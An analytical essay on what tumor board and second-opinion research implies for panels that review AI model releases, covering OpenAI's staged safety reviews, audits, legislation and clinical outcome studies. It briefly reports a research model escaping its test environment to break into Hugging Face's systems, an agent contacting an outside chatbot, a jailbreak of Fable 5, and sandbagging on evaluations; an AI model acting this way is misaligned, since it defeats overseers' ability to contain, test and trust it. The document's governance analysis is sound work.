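# What Evidence from Tumor Boards and Second Opinions Implies for Panels That Certify AI Systems

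## How tumor boards, second opinions and AI release reviews work

A tumor board is a regular meeting at which specialists review cancer patients one by one and recommend treatment. British hospitals call it a multidisciplinary team meeting, or MDT. Cancer medicine came to rely on these meetings because no single specialist can master surgery, radiotherapy, drug treatment and genetic testing. Hospitals also use second opinions, in which a doctor who had no part in the first judgment reassesses the case. Researchers have studied both practices for decades, looking at how often they change a treatment plan, who speaks in the meetings, and which mistakes are still missed.

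AI developers now face similar decisions. Before a company deploys a powerful new model, somebody has to read a large and incomplete set of technical evidence and judge whether the model is safe enough. A release decision is the choice to deploy the model, deploy it with conditions or hold it back, whether the users are the company's staff or the public. A release panel is a group that reviews the evidence and advises on, approves or certifies that decision. Its members may include AI reviewers, which are AI systems that read the evidence and give the panel their own judgment. How much such a panel can learn from hospitals depends on how similar the two procedures are.

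### A patient's path through a tumor board

Suppose a chest physician finds a mass in a patient's lung and a biopsy shows cancer. The physician refers the case to the hospital's thoracic board; hospitals usually run a separate board for each part of the body. Referral rules vary. British policy has for many years sent almost every new cancer patient to a multidisciplinary team (MDT), while many hospitals elsewhere refer only the difficult cases. Weekly boards at the Instituto do Câncer do Estado de São Paulo, a large public cancer center in Brazil, discuss the most complex cases, according to the review *Tumor boards and multidisciplinary cancer treatment* (2026).

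A coordinator then assembles a case file with the scans, the pathology report, test results, notes on the patient's other illnesses and, ideally, what the patient wants. The radiologist and the pathologist normally give the scans and tissue slides a second reading before the meeting. At the meeting, the treating doctor or a trainee presents the case in a few minutes, showing the images on a screen.

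The core members of a tumor board are usually a surgeon, a medical oncologist (who treats cancer with drugs), a radiation oncologist, an interventional radiologist (who performs procedures guided by scans) and a pathologist. Nurses, pharmacists, psychologists, nutritionists and geneticists may join them. For the lung patient, the debate will probably center on staging, i.e., how far the cancer has spread. An early tumor in a fit patient favors surgery. A frail patient may do better with stereotactic radiotherapy, which aims narrow high-dose beams at the tumor, and wider spread calls for drugs or a combination of treatments. Each specialist knows one of these options best, which is why they meet, but some may not speak up. *Tumor boards and multidisciplinary cancer treatment* cites a Brazilian survey of 206 professionals in which 21.1% of the physicians and 32.7% of the others reported hesitating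 to voice their opinions.

The discussion ends with the chair stating a recommendation, which someone enters in the patient's record. In 2007, Wright and colleagues proposed standards for membership, case selection, documentation and assessment, but the 2026 review still lists poor documentation and a lack of auditing among the field's gaps.

The board's recommendation is not binding. The treating doctor takes it to the patient, who may refuse it, and the doctor may also depart from it if, say, a new scan shows spread or the patient's heart is too weak for an operation. In a 2015 study of one hospital's weekly thoracic board, Schmidt and colleagues found that the meeting changed the plan in 40% of lung cancer cases and 26% of esophageal cancer cases. A Brazilian study recorded a change in 25.7% of 413 cases. Doctors followed 97% of the recommendations in the Schmidt study, but adherence varies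 elsewhere. These figures measure the boards' influence on treatment, and a changed plan may be better or worse than the one it replaced. Some studies link boards to longer survival, though the patients who reach a board often already differ from those who don't.

### Kinds of second opinion

Most second opinions are informal. A doctor stops a colleague in the corridor, describes the case and asks what the colleague would do. This takes almost no effort, but the colleague hears only what the doctor thought worth mentioning, and usually nobody keeps a record. A structured second opinion sets rules for who gives the opinion, what that person may see, and how the doctors settle a disagreement.

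Some second opinions are mandatory for certain types of case, whether or not the doctor has doubts. Many cancer centers re-read the pathology slides of every patient who arrives from another hospital before they operate. In the 1970s and 1980s, American insurers required a second surgeon's opinion before they would pay for certain elective operations. Mandatory review covers the mistakes doctors are confident about, which an informal system misses because it relies on doctors to ask for a second opinion when they are unsure.

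Other rules determine what the reviewer sees. In a blinded review, the second reviewer doesn't know the first reviewer's conclusion and so can't drift toward it. A reviewer who knows the earlier conclusion has more context and may spot a specific error in the reasoning, but the two opinions are then no longer independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that they are correct.

In many European breast screening programs, two radiologists read every mammogram, in some places without knowing each other's result. If both see nothing suspicious, the woman gets a normal result. If they disagree, a third reader or a small consensus group decides whether to call her back for more tests. Only disagreements get this extra review, so when dense tissue hides a cancer from both radiologists, the mammogram does not get a third reading. This is a shared error, a mistake that several reviewers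 make on the same case for the same reason, and extra readers of the same kind do not remove it.

### How a model reaches release

AI companies also review models in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI had tightened its requirements after July 2026, when a research model got out of its isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

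During research, OpenAI keeps models off the internet because it does not yet trust alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm by itself. In internal deployment, staff begin to use the model outside that isolation, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before this, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can follow its behavior. For public release, OpenAI runs further evaluations, reports the results in a "system card" and, for the most capable models, has outside parties run tests. A panel that reviewed only the public release would start after much of the risk had begun.

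OpenAI's closest equivalent to a tumor board is its Safety Advisory Group. Under the second version of the company's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), staff run automated evaluations and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. The group decides whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement, or whether it needs deeper testing first. If the model has reached either level, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or propose different conditions and stronger safeguards.

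OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a delegate, makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who has the final say within the group. Leadership can decide without the group's participation, and under the framework the group has no power to "filibuster". A safety committee of the board may review decisions, and the board may reverse them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework. In the November account, the advisory group may still check decisions at each stage, and the board committee still has oversight.

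In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI made its release conditional on stronger safeguards.

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, if the company judges that a model's remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, it does not deploy the model until further measures reduce the risk. If it accepts the risk, it must record its justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Few tumor boards record anything similar. The company "may" ask outside experts for input but does not have to.

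Some developers also want to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and outside reviewers have examined one from Google DeepMind. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, since each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity. For now, a release panel should expect test results and reports, with only part of the argument that connects them.

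### Outside assessors and levels of assurance

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models before deployment and through external interfaces, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* from GovAI, a research institute. GovAI recommends embedded assessments instead, in which independent evaluators get roughly the same access as an employee to a developer's systems, staff and documents. It recommends that the work be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations for a pilot: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring, under protocols that cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

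Readers' confidence in an outside review should depend on what the reviewer could check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for this, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about one system. At AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and look at the organization as a whole. At AAL-4, they could rule out material deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically or organizationally feasible yet. The paper also recommends that every finding state its assumptions and expire automatically when one of them fails, because a model can change within days of an audit.

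Medicine has had little need for such a scale, because a second reader can usually look at the same slide as the first and hospitals generally don't prepare slides to mislead. An outside reviewer of an AI model has to consider what the developer left out.

### Three meanings of "certify"

People use "certify" to mean advise, approve or attest, and a panel's duties differ for each. A panel that advises gives its opinion to whoever makes the decision, as tumor boards and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group do. A panel that approves makes the decision itself, so the developer cannot release the model without the panel's consent. A panel that attests tells outsiders, in a signed statement, what it checked and what it found. The developer still decides whether to release the model, but customers, insurers and governments may rely on the statement.

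The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would make attestation a legal requirement for some AI developers. It lapses in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it. Its strictest rules would apply to developers that have revenues above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Each would have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private auditor with a federal license. At least every six months, the IVO would report on whether the developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which in the bill means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A senior official of the IVO would certify that the report is accurate and that the IVO was qualified and had no conflicts of interest. The developer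 would then publish a redacted copy of the report.

In this scheme, the signer vouches for the review. The judgment about risk appears in the body of the report. It covers the developer's safeguards as a whole, and its timing need not match any model's launch. People who hear that an IVO has "certified" a company could easily think somebody approved its newest model.

Nearly all the tumor board evidence comes from panels that advise. Specialists who know the treating doctor will weigh their advice may well speak more freely than those whose votes halt a product or whose names reassure the public. Copying the advisory form also has a drawback, because a doctor who departs from a board's recommendation still needs consent from the patient, who bears the risk, whereas a chief executive can override a safety group without consent from anyone the model might harm.

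### Who can block a release

As of December 2026, three kinds of body can keep a model from its users: the developer's leadership and board, the US federal government through export controls, and the European Commission within the EU. The organizations that do most of the outside testing do not have this power.

In the United States, developers choose whether to submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and judges that too small for systematic testing. Even so, on June 12, 2026, the government issued an export-control directive that suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. Another company had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's guardrails, and had alerted officials who had the power to block the model but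 had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining its decision. Sexton objects that the order was not based on a systematic evaluation, and that the government responded very differently to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable.

State law relies on disclosure. Under California's SB 53, developers design their own risk management and publish the evidence for it, and government bodies can verify their claims. The law does not require developers to obtain approval before release. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy.

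Britain has a highly regarded body for testing AI, the AI Security Institute, but no power to act on its findings. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that the institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release or action when the institute and a company disagree. It also lists the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment as a gap. The institute's own *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute does not wish to mandate requirements for developers.

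The European Commission has the broadest standing authority. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Commission to a risk, and the panel's role is only advisory. The Commission can intervene, but companies don't need its permission to launch a model.

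The FRONTIER Act would give the US federal government a second way to block a model, besides export controls. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use by emergency order. Sexton sees a gap in the bill, which does not require the IVO or the government to decide whether to block a model before it is released to the public. The developer would still make that decision, and would only have to describe in its published framework how it does so.

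### Differences that decide what carries over

Six differences between hospital panels and release panels determine how far a clinical finding can travel.

| Difference | Tumor boards and second opinions | AI release decisions | Effect on clinical findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case volume | Often dozens of patients at one weekly meeting | A handful of major models a year at each developer | Methods that need long runs of cases, such as scoring each reviewer's accuracy, carry over poorly |
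| Outcome feedback | Recurrence or death, usually within months or years, for each patient | Harm may surface within hours or never, and its absence proves little | Survival results have no direct equivalent |
| Bearer of harm | The patient, who can refuse treatment | Many people who never agreed to the risk | The doctor's freedom to depart from advice is a poor model for a developer's |
| Commercial stake | Real but usually limited, e.g., fees for procedures | The developer's revenue depends on the answer, and the developer often picks or pays the reviewers | Release panels need stricter independence rules than hospitals have tested |
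| Reversibility | Doctors can stop a drug but cannot undo an operation | A developer can withdraw a model it hosts but cannot recall published weights | Quick, provisional recommendations suit staged releases and do not suit open weights |
| Test awareness | A tumor looks the same whether or not anyone examines it | A model may recognize a test and behave differently | No clinical finding covers this |

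Findings about how reviewers behave are the most likely to apply to AI release panels. Junior staff are likely to stay quiet in front of a senior engineer, as some do in front of a senior surgeon, and tired people read files badly in any profession. Findings about results depend on case volume and outcome feedback, and release panels differ greatly from tumor boards in both. The Brazilian figure of 25.7% from 413 cases has a margin of error of about four percentage points at 95% confidence. A release panel with the same rate after ten decisions would have a margin of roughly 27 points, too wide to distinguish a panel that rarely changes anything from one that changes half of what it reviews.

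Feedback on AI can be fast. 日本時事新聞 reports that when an OpenAI agent in training contacted an outside chatbot on September 20, 2026, monitors detected it within 15 minutes. It is harder to interpret a release after which no attack is reported. The safeguards may have worked, nobody may have tried an attack, or nobody may have noticed one. When a panel holds back a model, nobody can observe what its release would have done, whereas a hospital can still follow a patient who declines surgery.

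Surgeons also have a commercial stake in many health systems, where they earn more when they operate. But hospitals seldom depend on a single recommendation the way a developer may depend on a launch. Sexton warns that poorly designed IVOs could become rubber stamps because the developers they assess would pay them. The House of Representatives bill tries to prevent this with conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing a license. It also forbids making payment for a separate yearly compliance audit depend on the result.

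In both fields, some decisions are harder to reverse than others. The suspension of Fable 5 showed that a government can cut off a hosted model after launch. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observes that open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, are difficult to control once released. Reviewing an open-weight release is therefore more like deciding whether to amputate than like choosing a drug that can be changed the next month.

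An AI model may recognize that it is being tested and change its behavior, a problem pathologists don't face with tissue samples. OpenAI uses the term sandbagging for a model's ability and tendency to respond to evaluations in a way that differs significantly from its performance under real conditions. The company's remedy is either to find a testing method that overcomes the behavior or to assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. Even the lowest tier of its scale for loss-of-control risk includes models that can understand, if prompted, that they are under evaluation and that may subtly underperform when instructed to. Two blinded reviewers who read the same test results from a model that underperformed this way would both be misled, and their agreement would reflect an error already present in the results.

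## What outcome studies show about the value of a panel

Panels take many hours of expert time, so anyone considering one will want to know whether they improve results. Cancer researchers have mostly studied this by comparing how long patients live with and without a tumor board, but they have had to do so without trials that randomly assign patients to board discussion. In *The Effects of Multidisciplinary Team Meetings on Clinical Practice*, Kočo, Weekenstroo and colleagues (2021) screened more than 13,000 articles on colorectal, lung, prostate and breast cancer and found 41 usable studies, all observational. They add that a randomized trial may no longer be feasible because many hospitals consider board discussion mandatory and withholding it could be unethical.

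Researchers therefore compare patients, hospitals or periods that also differed in other ways. Most report a hazard ratio, the death rate in one group divided by the death rate in another over the follow-up. A ratio of 0.82 means the first group's death rate was 18% lower than the second's.

### Glasgow and the Veterans Affairs hospitals

The best evidence in favor of boards comes from Glasgow. In the early 1990s, the area's director of public health learned that breast cancer survival varied widely between local hospitals, and that the hospital with the highest survival already took a multidisciplinary approach. In October 1995, the Greater Glasgow health board introduced multidisciplinary teams for all breast cancer patients, while surgeons in neighboring parts of the west of Scotland went on making treatment decisions alone. *Effects of multidisciplinary team working on breast cancer survival*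 (Kesson, Allardice and colleagues, 2012) used registry records of 13,722 women to compare the two areas before and after the change.

Before October 1995, women in Glasgow died of breast cancer at a rate 11% higher than women in the neighboring areas (hazard ratio 1.11), and afterwards at a rate 18% lower (0.82). For deaths from any cause, the ratio fell from 1.06 to 0.89. Five-year breast cancer survival rose from 71.3% to 79.2% in Glasgow and from 73.6% to 75.9% in the neighboring areas, so Glasgow gained 5.6 percentage points more. This design deals with two common problems. The new system covered all patients in the area, so doctors could not reserve it for the fitter ones, and the neighboring areas show how much survival was improving anyway.

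The study design cannot separate the effect of the weekly meeting from the effects of the other changes in 1995. Each of the five new teams had a lead surgeon who performed more than 50 breast cancer operations a year. The teams followed written guidelines and audited their own work, and their lead clinicians met the director of public health regularly to discuss the results. Doctors outside the five centers who operated on few patients had to stop treating breast cancer. Before the reform, five-year survival in Glasgow's hospitals ranged from 36.7% to 76.8%; in the five that remained, it ranged from 78.5% to 80.2%. Closing the weakest services could have produced much of that improvement without any meeting. Kesson and colleagues think specialist surgery is unlikely to explain the whole gain, but they note that it is about as large as the advantage earlier Scottish research found for specialist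 surgeons over non-specialists.

There are also smaller reasons to doubt the Glasgow study. Breast cancer survival there jumped above its earlier trend in 1996, but the matching rise in overall survival was not statistically significant. Officials began the reform because some hospitals had poor results, and unusually poor results tend to move back toward the average even without intervention. Two of the study's five authors had helped bring about the reform, one as director of public health and the other as the surgeon who wrote the guidelines.

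The best-known negative result comes from US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals. Keating, Landrum and Lamont (2012) surveyed 138 VA medical centers, a quarter of which had no tumor board, and linked the answers to the records of patients diagnosed between 2001 and 2004. They tested 27 measures of recommended treatment, use of services and survival. Seven differed between centers with and without boards at the usual 5% threshold, but one or two would be expected to differ by chance alone. Only one difference remained after a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. Patients with small cell lung cancer that had not spread widely were more likely to get both chemotherapy and radiotherapy at centers with a board (about 62%, against 28% at centers without one).

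Survival hardly differed, as the figures in The ASCO Post's *Study Shows Little Association of Multidisciplinary Tumor Boards with Measures of Care* show.

| Cancer and follow-up | No board | One general board | Board for that cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon, alive at 3 years | 57.5% | 58.2% | 60.2% |
| Rectal, alive at 3 years | 52.5% | 56.2% | 54.6% |
| Non-small cell lung, alive at 1 year | 41.3% | 39.5% | 41.0% |
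| Small cell lung, alive at 1 year | 25.2% | 26.2% | 26.6% |

Some differences favored centers without boards. Among patients with one type of lymphoma, 74.6% at centers with a general board received the drug rituximab with their chemotherapy, compared with 89.3% at centers with no board.

Because the VA study compares whole centers, it avoids bias from doctors choosing which patients to send to a board. But it records only whether a center had a board. A center whose board discussed one patient in ten counted the same as one whose board discussed everyone, which would dilute any real effect. Keating, in *Expert Point of View*, suggests that a board's effect probably depends on who takes part and what role the board has. She adds that boards may help most with complex decisions, whereas her study mainly measured whether patients received the care that guidelines recommend.

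In a later study, *Tumor Board Participation Among Physicians*, Kehl, Landrum and colleagues (2015) surveyed 1,601 oncologists and surgeons about their participation in tumor boards and examined the outcomes of 4,620 patients with lung or colorectal cancer. Patients with advanced disease lived longer if their doctors took part every week, according to The ASCO Post's *Impact of Tumor Boards on Cancer Care*. A caveat in the same article is that hospitals with boards probably have more expertise to begin with.

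### Three biases in a Swedish study

Most studies compare individual patients whom a board discussed with those it did not. For example, *Association of multidisciplinary team meetings and survival in gastric cancer patients* (Engborg, Hedberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 7,813 Swedes diagnosed with stomach cancer between 2006 and 2021. Boards made the treatment recommendation for 5,279 of them. Median survival was 12.0 months for these patients and 5.9 months for the rest. After adjustment for sex, age, general fitness, cancer stage, year of diagnosis and recommended treatment, the hazard ratio for death was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 0.95).

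A board that doubled survival would be among the most effective treatments for stomach cancer. Most of the six-month gap, however, has other explanations.

Selection bias is a difference in outcomes that arises because the cases sent to a panel already differed from the others. In Sweden, 46% of the patients whom no board discussed were 80 or older, against 24% of board patients, and 17.8% spent most of the day in bed or a chair, against 9.0%. Adjustment can correct for recorded differences, but the register had little information on other illnesses and can't show why a doctor brought one frail 85-year-old to the board and not another. The doctor may have noticed that the first was stronger than her scores suggested. Engborg and colleagues found that board patients lived longer even among the oldest and sickest, and they argue that age and advanced disease alone should not exclude a patient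 from discussion. But board patients in that group could also have lived longer because doctors chose the stronger ones.

Missing data make the adjustment harder. The register had no cancer stage for 29.4% of patients whom no board discussed, compared with 9.8% of board patients. The main analysis covered only the 6,272 people whose relevant records were complete. When the researchers estimated the missing values from the other data, the hazard ratio was 0.88. That result is reassuring only if the other data predict the missing stage well, and they may not for patients who were too ill for a full set of scans.

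More thorough staging can also make survival look better without lengthening anyone's life. Suppose extra scans find a small metastasis in a patient who would otherwise have counted as stage III, which moves the patient to stage IV. Average survival rises in both stages, because the patient was sicker than most in stage III but is healthier than most in stage IV. Epidemiologists call this the Will Rogers phenomenon. If boards lead to better scans, their patients will seem to do better at each stage even when the treatment is the same.

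A second bias is immortal time bias. Patients who die before the meeting are counted as patients without a board, so the board group includes a period when, by definition, nobody dies. *Addressing immortal time bias in precision medicine* warns that this falsely inflates survival in the treated group. In the Swedish study, the median wait from diagnosis to meeting was 17 days, and 292 patients died within that time. If no board had discussed any of them, they would make up more than a tenth of the comparison group. When the researchers excluded these deaths, the hazard ratio moved from 0.89 to 0.92 (confidence interval 0.87 to 0.99).

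That correction is only partial, because 17 days was the median and about half of the board patients had to survive longer than that to reach their meeting. A better method counts each patient as undiscussed until the day of the meeting and as discussed from then on. *Time dependent outcomes modeling in a real-world analysis* applies this method to the start of treatment among 949 patients of a Hamburg board that matches drugs to tumor genetics. The bias is easiest to see in studies that count meetings. In a German matched comparison, *Higher number of multidisciplinary tumor board meetings per case*, patients with three or more board meetings lived longer than patients with none. But a patient who dies within weeks of diagnosis has little chance of a third meeting, however good the board is.

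The third bias comes from when patients fell ill. Boards made 21.7% of treatment recommendations in 2006 and about 90% by 2019. As a result, 84.6% of the patients whom no board discussed fell ill before 2014, compared with 38.3% of board patients. Comparing the two groups is therefore partly a comparison of older and newer medicine. Over these years, scans improved, treatment began sooner, and chemotherapy before surgery became an option. The researchers adjusted for the year of diagnosis, but they assumed a steady yearly trend, which only crudely captures changes that came at different times and helped some patients more than others. In the second half of the period, only 391 patients went without a board, and they were an unusual group.

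Most of these biases exaggerate the board's benefit, but one feature of the analysis could understate it. The researchers adjusted for the recommended treatment, but recommending treatment is the board's job. Suppose a surgeon would have offered a patient only supportive care, and the board recommends chemotherapy to slow the cancer. In the Swedish regression, patients recommended this kind of palliative treatment died at a rate about 31% lower than those recommended supportive care (hazard ratios of 1.61 and 2.35 against the same baseline). If the treatment caused that difference, the board's decision greatly helped the patient, but the analysis would count the benefit under treatment and leave it out of the board's figure of 0.89.

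Leaving treatment out of the regression would not solve the problem. Doctors recommend supportive care mostly for people who are already dying, so the board would get credit for having fewer of these patients. The 0.89 figure is best read as the remaining difference between patients with and without a board who have similar records and the same recommended treatment. It doesn't measure the total effect of having a board, which could be larger or zero.

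### Other cancers and pooled results

A companion study of esophageal cancer, *Multidisciplinary team meetings improve survival in patients with esophageal cancer* (Lindblad, Jestin and colleagues, 2024), followed 6,837 Swedish patients and found a larger difference. Median survival was 10.7 months for patients whose cases went to a board and 4.5 months for the rest, with an adjusted hazard ratio of 0.72. Counting survival from 21 days after diagnosis, the median wait for a meeting, did not significantly change the result. The researchers also had better data on other illnesses, education and marital status than the stomach cancer study.

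Even so, doctors planned treatment aimed at a cure for 46.7% of board patients and only 17.3% of the others. It is hard to say how much of this difference the board caused. Lindblad and colleagues point out that when two patients have the same recorded stage and fitness, the doctor is more likely to present the one who is actually healthier. Despite the title of their paper, they conclude that "patient selection is significant". The two Swedish studies also share a national register and some authors, so their agreement is weaker support than two unrelated studies would give.

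Pooling many studies makes the estimate more precise but does not remove a bias they share. *Multidisciplinary team management and the survival of head and neck cancer patients* (Qasem, Aldamen and colleagues, 2026) covers nine studies with 42,937 patients. The seven studies with usable survival data gave a pooled hazard ratio of 0.87 (0.78 to 0.97). Results varied widely between studies, and an estimated 75% of the variation was beyond what chance would explain. The benefit was not statistically significant among patients with stage IV disease or in the American studies, although both groups of studies were small.

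All nine studies used existing records, so all are open to selection bias, and adding more studies of this kind would not correct it. Two Taiwanese studies of mouth cancer supply about 84% of the patients. Both used nationwide data, one for 2004 to 2007 and the other for 2005 to 2010, so some patients may be counted twice.

Wider reviews found similar results. Among the 41 studies that Kočo and colleagues collected, twelve found significantly better survival with boards and three found no significant difference. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as very low in 39 of the studies and low in the other two. They also found 27 conference abstracts that met their criteria but gave too little information to use. Most never became full papers, which may mean that disappointing results went unpublished. *The impact of tumor board on cancer care* (Specchia, Frisicale and colleagues, 2020)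 summarized five earlier reviews covering 120 studies. The survival findings were mixed, and all five reviews received the lowest possible quality rating, "critically low".

### The Shanghai reorganization

If a board's effect depends on how well it works, comparing a poor board with a good one would be more useful than another comparison of board and no board. *The Improved Effects of a Multidisciplinary Team* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) appears to do this. It examined breast cancer surgery at the Fudan University Shanghai Cancer Center, which had reorganized its board step by step. The board gained a secretary in 2007, a pathologist in 2008 and a better-equipped meeting room in 2009. In 2010 the hospital limited the number of patients per meeting. Discussion time rose from 5–10 minutes per patient to 20–30, and members began to receive case information before the meeting.

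The researchers called the board disorganized up to 2010 and well organized from 2011. Board patients died at 2.8 times the rate of comparable patients without a board in the early period, and at 0.4 times the rate in the later one. Taken at face value, these results imply that a badly run panel is dangerous and a well-run one saves lives, which would matter a great deal to anyone designing a release panel.

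The data can't support that claim. The board discussed only 299 of the hospital's 16,354 patients, and they were much sicker than the rest. Half had stage 3 cancer, compared with about one in eight of the others. To make the groups comparable, the researchers paired 218 board patients with 218 similar patients whom the board had not discussed. They then split the patients by period, with 98 board patients and 101 others in the early years, and 120 and 117 in the later ones. Since the group sizes are unequal, some pairs must have had one member in each period, so the matching no longer guaranteed a fair comparison within either period.

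The comparison group is a bigger problem. Five-year survival rose from 58.8% to 78.8% among board patients, while it fell from 78.7% to 63.2% among the matched patients without a board. That fall makes up more than two-fifths of the reversal between the two groups, and reorganizing a meeting cannot harm patients it never discussed. After adjustment for stage and several other factors, the later comparison patients still died at 2.5 times the rate of the earlier ones. Something else must have changed, either in which patients were in the comparison group or in how the hospital followed them. The later five-year figures are also uncertain, because most of these patients had only about two years of recorded follow-up.

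Lu and colleagues suggest that the early board's results may have been poor because its patients were sicker than the records showed. This is plausible, but it also casts doubt on the later good result. If unrecorded differences between patients can nearly triple the death rate in one period, a change in who gets referred could lower it in the next. The share of patients going to the board fell from 2.5% to 1.5% after the hospital limited the board's meetings. The reorganization also took place almost entirely within the years that Lu and colleagues label disorganized. They accept that they cannot fully separate the effect of the board from the effect of the period.

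There are still good reasons to want preparation, a pathologist and adequate time, but the figures of 2.8 and 0.4 should not be among those reasons.

### How often boards change a diagnosis or a plan

Many researchers avoid the difficulties of survival data by simply measuring how often the plan after the meeting differs from the plan before it. Kočo and colleagues found 14 such studies, with rates from 1.6% to 58%.

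| Cancer | Studies | Range of plans changed | Average, weighted by patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 2 | 53–58% | 53.2% |
| Breast | 1 | 42.1% | 42.1% |
| Prostate | 6 | 1.6–43% | 27.1% |
| Colorectal | 5 | 6–29% | 16.2% |

The reviews that Specchia and colleagues summarized contain similar ranges. In one, boards changed 4% to 35% of diagnoses and 4.5% to 52% of treatment plans.

Some of this spread comes from the difficulty of the cases. Kočo and colleagues suggest that lung cancer plans change often because the guidelines are less complete and doctors revise them more frequently. The rate of change also depends on how firm the first plan was. In one colorectal study, the board changed 45.5% of the plans that doctors had marked as tentative and 9.6% of those they had marked as definite. A tentative plan is not really a decision for the board to overturn, so a hospital could raise its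 rate of change by encouraging doctors to bring vaguer plans.

How researchers measure change adds further uncertainty. The doctor who wrote the first plan often attends the meeting and may argue for it, which would make changes rarer. Other members may also know the plan and be swayed by it. In some studies, the doctors who made the initial plans also judged whether the board had changed them. Only a few studies hid the first plan from the board or asked an independent doctor to write it.

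Even an accurate rate of change is weak evidence of benefit. Suppose 85 of 100 patients have the right diagnosis before a board meets, and the board changes 20 diagnoses. At least 5 of those 20 must have been right, since only 15 patients had a wrong diagnosis. If the board corrects 13 mistakes and replaces 7 right diagnoses with wrong ones, 91 patients end up with the right diagnosis. If it instead corrects 8 mistakes and replaces 12 right diagnoses with wrong ones, only 81 do.

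To tell these boards apart, someone has to check the diagnoses against an independent standard, such as what the pathologist finds after surgery or what happens to the patient later. Few researchers have done this. In the reviews that Specchia and colleagues cover, two studies found that boards reached an accurate diagnosis in 89% and 93.5% of cases, but these figures alone don't show how often the referring doctors would have been right. Treatment plans are even harder to check, because nobody can observe how the same patient would have done under the plan the board rejected.

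A low rate of change is just as ambiguous. The board may be approving whatever plans it receives, or the doctors may have prepared good plans because they knew colleagues would examine them. The same caution applies to changes after second opinions.

The benefits of a board have to justify its cost, but evidence on cost is limited. The review by Kočo and colleagues includes a British estimate of £162,734 a year for a colorectal board. Two colorectal studies found that patients waited longer for surgery when a board discussed their cases, while a large American lung cancer study found that board discussion went with faster treatment and lower average costs.

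### What release panels can take from this

The survival figures from these studies don't apply to AI. A developer or government that cites tumor boards as proof that release panels prevent harm claims more than researchers have shown for tumor boards themselves. The case for convening a release panel has to rest mainly on how much harm a mistake could do, whether the developer could reverse it, and whether any one person understands all the evidence.

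The VA result is a warning about rules that require only that a panel exist. A company could meet such a rule with a group that gets its papers late and sees only the easy cases. Glasgow's reform combined a weekly meeting with written standards, regular audits and an end to treatment by doctors who saw few patients. Nobody knows which of these parts did the most good, so a developer that copies only the meeting has little reason to expect Glasgow's results.

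The biases in the hospital studies would also distort any comparison of reviewed and unreviewed AI releases. Developers are likely to send their most capable models to a panel, much as the sickest patients went to the board in Shanghai, so reviewed models might cause more incidents even if the panel did its job well. Timing would also distort the comparison, because a model can cause an incident before anyone decides whether to release it. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 was still in research, but a careless analyst could count such a case against models released without a panel. Models and safeguards also change so quickly that last year's releases make a poor comparison group for this year's. A developer would have too few releases to adjust for these differences the way the Swedish researchers did.

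A release panel can still measure how often it changes a decision, provided it avoids the weaknesses of the hospital studies. The team proposing a release should write down its intended decision, and how firm it is, before the panel meets. Someone who took no part in either judgment should then assess whether any change was an improvement.

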